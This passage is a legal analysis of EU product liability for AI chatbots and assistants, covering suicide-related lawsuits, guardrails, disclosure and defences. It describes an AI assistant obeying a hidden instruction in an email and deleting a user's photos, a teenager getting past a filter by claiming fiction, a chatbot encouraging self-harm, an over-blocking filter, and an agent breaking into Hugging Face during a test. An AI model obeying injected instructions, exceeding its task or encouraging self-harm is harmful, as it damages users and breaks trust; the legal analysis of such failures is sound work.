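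The petition is based more on the chatbot's general design than on missing filters. The features at issue are a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery, constant encouragement to keep talking, and round-the-clock availability. Some of these may be harmless alone but dangerous together. The Directive requires a court to consider all the circumstances, which suits such a claim because the court does not have to find one faulty part.

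The joint proceeding has kept growing. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated cases on 1 December. Late in 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

### A user who works to defeat the filter

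When a user bypasses a guardrail, the amount of effort it took matters most. Suppose a chatbot refuses to tell a teenager how much of a medicine is fatal, but answers when he says it is for a short story. Many other users will think of the same trick, so the developer should expect it. Recital 31 covers misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and a child's simple excuse seems to qualify. A filter this easy to bypass probably makes the chatbot defective.

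Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026 partly on this basis. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, but they also point out that some of its guardrails are easy to get around (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

At the other extreme, an adult spends two days using automated tools to extract instructions for a weapon from an AI model, and injures himself while building the weapon. He would very likely lose a claim that the model's guardrail was defective. Recital 46 describes reasonably foreseeable use as including what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and his conduct was not lawful. In addition, no filter on the market stops every attacker who has enough time.

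A neighbour hurt by the same weapon has a better claim, because the user's crime does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the product was defective, but she still has to prove the defect. If the developer used strong filters and tested them against serious attacks, the fact that somebody eventually got past them is weak evidence of a defect. The result should be different if the attacker only copied a phrase that had been on public forums for months, because the developer controlled the filter throughout and could have blocked the phrase.

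### An assistant hijacked by an email

A woman asks her AI assistant to summarise her inbox. A stranger's email contains a hidden instruction to delete her private photographs, which she has not backed up, and the assistant carries out the instruction.

Recital 32 allows a court to find a product defective because of a cybersecurity vulnerability, for example where the product does not meet a cybersecurity requirement that affects safety. Article 7(2) also requires the court to consider foreseeable interaction with other products. An email assistant will read emails from strangers, so the manufacturer cannot treat an attack contained in one as unforeseeable.

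The assistant is probably defective, however good its injection detector was, because a simple safeguard was available. The manufacturer could have switched off the delete function while the assistant summarised the inbox, or asked the user to confirm any deletion. Either measure would have worked even if the model was completely hijacked. The manufacturer can argue that nobody has solved prompt injection and that people therefore cannot expect immunity, but this is correct only about the model, not about the assistant as a whole.

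The answer is less clear if the user had asked the assistant to tidy up her files. The assistant would then need the delete function, and a confirmation for every file would make it nearly useless. A court would have to consider other measures, such as a recycle bin that keeps deleted files for 30 days. If the manufacturer had provided one and the attack emptied it, the court could more plausibly find no defect.

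### A threshold loosened to reduce refusals

A company receives complaints that its chatbot refuses too many harmless requests. It raises the score at which its self-harm filter reacts. Per million messages, of which 1,000 are dangerous, the results change as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous messages missed | 50 | 120 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 9,990 | about 3,000 |

Suppose a company changes a filter's setting, and a user is then injured after sending a message that the old setting would have caught. She cannot win merely by showing that the earlier version was safer, because under Article 7(3) a product is not defective solely because a better version exists, even if that version was already on the market. A company must be able to adjust its product without each change counting as an admission of a defect.

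The earlier version is still strong evidence that a safer design was feasible, since the company was using it the week before. The change avoided about 100 unnecessary refusals for each additional dangerous message the filter missed. That trade-off would be easy to justify in a filter against swearing, but it is much harder to defend when the filter is meant to detect suicidal intent, especially as the company had an alternative. It could have kept the low threshold for showing a helpline number and used the higher one only for refusing to answer. That would have removed most of the annoyance and kept most of the protection, so the chatbot is probably defective.

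Liability does not depend on fault, so the company's motive is formally irrelevant, but its internal records may still decide the case. A company can show that it made a sensible choice if it tested both settings, estimated the harm and wrote down its reasons. It has little evidence of this if its records contain only a target for fewer refusals.

### A filter that blocks urgent medical advice

A father types that his daughter has swallowed a handful of tablets and asks what to do. The filter mistakes his message for a question about self-harm and blocks it. He loses twenty minutes looking for help elsewhere, and the delay makes her injury worse.

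The manufacturer will argue that a refusal at most makes the chatbot less useful, and that the Directive protects only safety. For a general chatbot this is a good defence, provided the refusal tells the user to call the emergency services. The public can expect such a chatbot to avoid dangerous advice, but probably cannot expect it to act as a doctor. A refusal that gives an emergency number may even be the safest answer.

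The defence is much weaker for an assistant that a company presents as a source of medical help. People turn to it first because the company invited them to, so a refusal that offers no guidance takes up time they would otherwise have spent phoning for help. Article 7(2)(i) may also apply if the assistant or its filter is meant to prevent injury, since blocking a request for help defeats that purpose just as missing a danger does. A medical assistant that blocks a message about an obvious emergency without directing the user to help is probably defective.

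An output filter that scores every token can create a more direct danger by stopping an answer halfway. If the father reads the first two steps of an emergency procedure and the filter removes the third, he may do more harm than if he had done nothing. The product has then given him unsafe instructions, and the manufacturer can no longer claim that the product merely failed to help.

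## Proof, causation and who pays

In January 2027 a company launches an email assistant built on a language model that it rents from a large developer. It rents a prompt-injection detector from a third company. In March a user called Ana asks the assistant to summarise her inbox. A stranger's email contains a hidden instruction to delete her private photographs. The detector misses the instruction, the model follows it, and the assistant deletes the photographs. Ana has no backup, and a data recovery firm charges her €3,000 to restore what it can.

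If Ana lives in a country that has put the Product Liability Directive into national law, the assistant is a product and the Directive covers her recovery costs. The assistant was probably defective, because it could delete files during a task that only required reading. But under Article 10(1), Ana must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, to the standard of proof her national courts use. She has the email and an empty folder, while the companies have nearly all the other evidence.

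### Whom Ana can sue

Under Article 8, Ana can sue the assistant company as the manufacturer. She can also sue the model company or the detector company if a defect in its component made the assistant defective. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out.

If one of these companies is outside the EU, Ana can also sue its importer or its authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU with a written mandate to act for it. The AI Act requires most non-EU developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, who seems to fit this definition. Article 15 of the Product Liability Directive forbids any company from limiting its liability to Ana through its terms of service.

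A €3,000 claim is hardly worth a lawsuit against three technology companies, but the same email may have hijacked thousands of assistants. Consumer organisations can bring product liability claims on behalf of many people under the EU's rules on representative actions (Michot and Kristensen, 2026, *The New EU Product Liability Reform*). Only five member states allow such an action to include people who have not signed up.

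### What the companies have to disclose

Article 9 requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. Ana can probably do this with the email, her request for a summary and the time at which the files disappeared. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, so she cannot demand every document about the model. The court can restrict access to trade secrets and can require the company to present the evidence in a form a non-specialist can understand.

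| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Detector log | Whether the detector checked the email, and what score it gave |
| Tool log | What triggered the deletion, and whether any software checked the command first |
| Test results | How often similar attacks succeeded before launch and after each update |
| Threshold decisions | Which error rates the company accepted, and why |
| Customer reports | Whether the company already knew of this attack |
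| Contracts and integration guides | Which company had to restrict the delete function |

The detector's score alone could change the case. Say the assistant is set to block any email that scores above 0.8. If the stranger's email scored 0.2, the detector missed the attack completely. If it scored 0.75, Ana will want to know who chose the threshold. If it scored 0.95, the detector worked, but the assistant company's software failed to block the email.

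Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* warns that AI systems are often "black boxes" and that explaining them to a judge is expensive and may expose trade secrets. This is a serious problem if the dispute is about why the model followed the instructions in the email. A guardrail's scores, thresholds and tool permissions are much easier to understand, so a claim about the guardrail may be easier to prove than one about the model.

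Ana should act quickly, because some vendors keep logs for only 30 or 90 days and Article 9 covers only evidence the defendant has. She also has a reason to sue all three companies. The Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so if she sues only the assistant company, she may never see the detector company's test results.

German courts have generally had no such disclosure in civil cases, according to Michot and Kristensen. They add that in Germany and Italy, a company's communications with its in-house lawyers are largely unprotected. An in-house lawyer's memo about the risks of a higher threshold could therefore be used as evidence there. France has recently extended protection to such advice.

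The companies can also request evidence from Ana. The assistant company might ask for her settings, to find out whether she had turned off a warning, or for evidence of whether she used the photographs for work.

### When a court presumes a defect

Article 10 contains four presumptions of defectiveness. A defendant can rebut each, for example by showing that the assistant was as safe as people could expect.

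#### Refusal to disclose

If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9, the court presumes that its product was defective. Michot and Kristensen point out that the Directive does not define such a failure, so national courts will have to decide how to treat late or partial disclosure.

A company that never kept logs has none to withhold. Under recital 46, a court should also presume a defect if the product lacks a logging function that the law requires. But the AI Act requires such a function only in high-risk systems, and an email assistant is usually not high-risk. A company with poor records may therefore avoid both presumptions.

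#### Breach of a safety requirement

A court also presumes a defect if the product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement "intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered". Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) argues that the AI Act's rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity should count as such requirements because they shape the product itself. The firm doubts whether process duties such as risk management, human oversight and documentation count, since a company can breach them and still have a safe product. But it later names failure to maintain a risk management system as a breach that can trigger the presumption.

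The distinction is useful, but many articles of the AI Act contain both kinds of duty. A missing risk report does not make an assistant dangerous, but the article on risk management also requires the provider to remove risks through design where feasible, and a needless delete function would breach that requirement. The article on human oversight also requires a system that people can effectively oversee, which is a property of the product. A court should therefore ask whether the particular duty describes how the product must be, whatever the article's title.

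This presumption hardly helps Ana, because Article 15 of the AI Act, on robustness and cybersecurity, covers only high-risk systems. Freshfields also lists Article 55, but that article concerns large-scale risks from the most capable models, and the loss of one user's photographs is hardly one of them. The Cyber Resilience Act is a better fit for software that users install, although its main requirements apply only from December 2027. Michot and Kristensen add the Digital Markets Act, which is harder to justify because it regulates competition, not safety.

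A duty that does not apply yet cannot trigger the presumption, because it is not mandatory. If Ana's assistant were a high-risk system under Annex III, Article 15 would start to apply to it only nine months after she lost her files. Ana could still cite Article 15 as evidence of the safety people may expect, but a court should give this limited weight because lawmakers postponed the duty.

#### Obvious malfunction

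The third presumption applies when an obvious malfunction causes the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances. Recital 46 gives the example of an exploding glass bottle. The European Law Institute notes that a court first needs some idea of what the product should never do.

Ana has a strong argument. She asked for a summary, and an assistant should never delete files in response. The company could reply that an attack is not an ordinary circumstance, but either foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances is enough, and summarising email is plainly foreseeable use.

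The presumption would help Ana less if she had asked the assistant to tidy up her files, because some deletions would then be normal. It is also hard to apply to content filters. When a filter known to miss 5% of harmful messages misses one, a court cannot tell from that error alone whether the filter has malfunctioned.

#### Excessive difficulty

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that what she is asking the court to presume is likely but, despite disclosure, still faces excessive difficulty in proving it. Technical complexity is the main example of such difficulty. Under recital 48, Ana has to argue that the difficulty exists, but she does not have to prove it or explain how the AI system works.

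The presumption lowers the standard of proof Ana has to meet, which could decide the case in a country that usually requires near certainty. Freshfields goes too far in calling this a de facto reversal of the burden of proof, because Ana must still show that a defect was likely, and recital 48 expressly refers to the aim of "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof".

Good disclosure makes the presumption harder to obtain. If the logs clearly show an unrestricted delete command, the assistant company can argue that the case is not excessively difficult to prove, but Ana can then probably use the logs to prove the defect directly.

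### Whether the defect caused the loss

Under Article 10(3), the court presumes causation if Ana establishes a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Lost files are a typical result of an unrestricted delete function. Ana could also easily prove causation without the presumption, because the assistant could not have deleted anything if the function had been off.

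A claim based on a weak detector is harder, since a better detector might have missed the same email. Suppose the detector catches a share d₀ of such attacks, and a feasible better one catches a larger share d₁, including everything the first one catches. The chance that the better detector would have stopped an attack that the first one missed is

(d₁ − d₀) / (1 − d₀)

If the detectors catch 70% and 95%, the chance is 25/30, or about 83%. If they catch 70% and 75%, the chance is only about 17%, and the detector company could probably rebut the presumption. An expert can often get better evidence by running the actual email through both detectors.

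The Directive does not define causation. The European Law Institute explains that causation depends in some national laws on whether the damage was foreseeable and in others on whether it was direct, and that these laws also differ on cases with several possible causes. Member states can keep these rules as long as they do not undermine the Directive's effectiveness.

#### When a person makes the final decision

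Ana's assistant acted without asking her to confirm. Suppose instead that the attacker's email had misdescribed the folder, so the assistant displayed the question "Delete 4,000 temporary files?" and Ana clicked yes. Her decision would then come between the software's output and the damage. The European Law Institute calls such risks "intermediated" and concludes that the Directive leaves them to national law.

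Ana should still succeed where the test is foreseeability, because tricking the user into approval is an obvious attack. The companion chatbot that encourages a user to attempt suicide is a harder case. A court that insists on a direct cause could hold that the user's own act broke the causal chain. On this view, the failure of a self-harm filter could almost never count as a cause, even though the filter exists to prevent that act.

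A better answer is a guiding principle from a 2020 study by Wendehorst and Duller, which the European Law Institute cites. The principle treats a person's foreseeable reaction to software as part of how the software operates, but excludes risks that come only from displayed content, such as advice in a video. National courts do not have to follow it. They will also have to decide how to treat cases where something else, such as bullying at school, contributed to the suicide attempt. The presumption in Article 10(3) may help claimants less here than with deleted files, because courts are to judge what is typical mainly from similar cases, and there are few so far.

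### The attacker's part and Ana's own

The attacker is the most to blame, but Ana will probably never find him. Under Article 13(1), his act does not reduce the companies' liability if a defect also contributed to the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. But if the assistant was not defective, she can claim only against the attacker.

Under Article 13(2), a court may reduce or exclude Ana's compensation if she was also at fault. The recital's example is a user who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. Ana might also be at fault if she had ignored a clear warning about this email. Her approval of a deletion should count less against her if the assistant asked her to confirm dozens of actions a day.

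The companies will probably argue that Ana should have kept a backup. A court might reduce her compensation somewhat, since many people know to keep one. But the assistant company could have kept deleted files for 30 days at little cost, and it knew far more than she did about how easily an email could hijack its product.

### Defences

#### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Article 11(1)(e) exempts a company from liability if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Recital 52 refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. The recital also refers to the whole period in which the manufacturer controlled the product, which for a hosted assistant includes the day of the attack.

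Arguing that nobody had seen this particular hidden instruction before would not help the assistant company if the defect was the unrestricted delete function. Engineers have long known that a model may obey instructions in an email, so the company could have discovered the defect without predicting the exact words of the attack.

Article 11(1)(e) covers defects that nobody could discover. Prompt injection is a known weakness, so arguing that nobody has solved it does not help either. Whether people have to accept a known weakness that nobody can fully remove is part of the earlier question of whether the assistant was defective.

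The defence is more plausible for the detector company. The company might succeed if an attacker used a new way of encoding text that no published research had suggested and no reasonable test would have revealed, but it would have to prove the state of knowledge. The defence may also be unavailable in some countries, because Article 18 lets member states keep existing exceptions to it or create new ones for particular products.

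#### Defects that arose later

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, a related service, a substantial modification or a lack of necessary safety updates within the manufacturer's control. If an update in February made the detector skip white text, the manufacturer therefore cannot avoid liability by showing that the detector passed its tests in January.

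Article 11(2) narrows only the exemption for later defects, although Bird & Bird writes more broadly that the Directive "may narrow exemptions for software-related issues". Software companies keep the defences for undiscoverable defects and for defects that result from complying with legal requirements. The second defence is unlikely to help here, because no law required the assistant to delete files while it summarised an inbox.

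### Dividing the loss between the companies

Under Article 12(1), companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so Ana can collect the full €3,000 from any one of them. If the detector company is bankrupt, she can still recover everything from another. The company that pays can then seek contributions from the others under national law, as Article 14 provides.

Article 11(1)(f) gives a component manufacturer an extra defence if the assistant's defect is attributable to the assistant's design or to instructions from the assistant company. The model company can argue that it warned developers about prompt injection and that the assistant company enabled the delete function anyway. The detector company can raise the same defence if its detector performed as promised, but its case is much weaker if the detector had a bug.

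National law and the companies' contracts determine the final shares, so the table shows only likely results.

| Main reason for the loss | Who probably bears the final cost |
|---|---|
| The delete function was on during a summary | Assistant company |
| The assistant company chose a much higher threshold than the vendor advised | Assistant company |
| A bug made the detector skip hidden text | Detector company, at least in part |
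| An unannounced update made the model much easier to hijack | Model company, at least in part |

Under Article 12(2), the assistant company cannot recover its payment from the detector company if the assistant company waived that right by contract and the detector company was a microenterprise or small enterprise when it placed the detector on the market. To qualify, the detector company and its linked companies must together have had fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets. The waiver does not affect Ana's rights.

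It is less clear whether a large model developer can get the same protection. The Directive expressly allows the waiver only for small software companies, which could imply that larger ones cannot rely on it. But Article 14 leaves recourse to national law, so courts will probably enforce a liability cap between two companies where national contract law allows it. The assistant company could then bear most of a loss that the model company helped to cause.

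#### If a deployer switched the detector off

Suppose Ana's internet provider offers the assistant to its customers under the assistant company's name and turns off the detector to save money. The Directive has no separate category for deployers. The provider counts as a manufacturer only if it presents itself as one, for example by adding its own brand, or if it substantially modifies the assistant outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others.

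If the assistant company built a switch for the detector and let customers use it, the change stays within the company's control. The company remains liable for a resulting defect, and Article 13(1) prevents it from reducing Ana's compensation by blaming the internet provider. Ana may still have a negligence or contract claim against the provider under national law.

If the provider bypassed a technical lock, it probably made a substantial modification, because the change was unforeseen and increased the risk. The provider would then be liable as a manufacturer. The assistant company could argue that the missing detector was a later defect outside its control, but that defence would not cover the unrestricted delete function, which was there from the start. If Ana turned the detector off herself, a court could reduce her compensation, unless the setting was so misleading that she was not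 at fault.

### Claims based on fault

If Ana used the photographs for work as well as privately, the Directive does not cover their deletion. She would need another legal basis, such as a contract or national negligence law. For negligence, she would normally have to prove that a company was careless.

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with such claims. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume causation. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it expected to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports. It published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025.

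The proposal would have helped Ana less than its supporters suggest. Its rules on evidence covered only high-risk systems. For other systems, a court could presume causation only if it would have been excessively difficult for the claimant to prove, and she still had to establish fault.

Without it, her position depends on the country. Bird & Bird explains that in France a claimant must prove fault or negligence, but a court can infer it from serious, precise and consistent evidence, including a breach of the AI Act. A professional who controls an AI system may also be liable for damage it causes. German law has a separate fault-based claim against manufacturers, which covers property used for work. Courts often presume negligence in these claims.

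The German claim probably survives the new Directive, although Michot and Kristensen consider this unsettled because the Directive bars member states from keeping stricter rules within its scope. Article 2(4) preserves claims on grounds other than a product's defectiveness, and the European Law Institute reads that provision as confirming earlier case law that allowed claims based on fault.

Some members of the European Parliament want the withdrawn directive back. In a debate on 22 October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela answered that national governments had been reluctant and that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, opposed more regulation. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued in an earlier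 interview that fines do not compensate victims and that fault and causation remain hard to prove.

The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay. The new product rules already work in much the same way for defective software that injures someone or deletes private files. Her comparison is better as an argument about what those rules leave out, such as leaks, purely financial losses and damage to businesses.

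*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Van Sparrentak also wants a liability act that covers AI testing and development. This would fill a gap. When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face could not claim under the Product Liability Directive because it is a company. Even a private person whose files the agent had deleted might have had no product claim, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.
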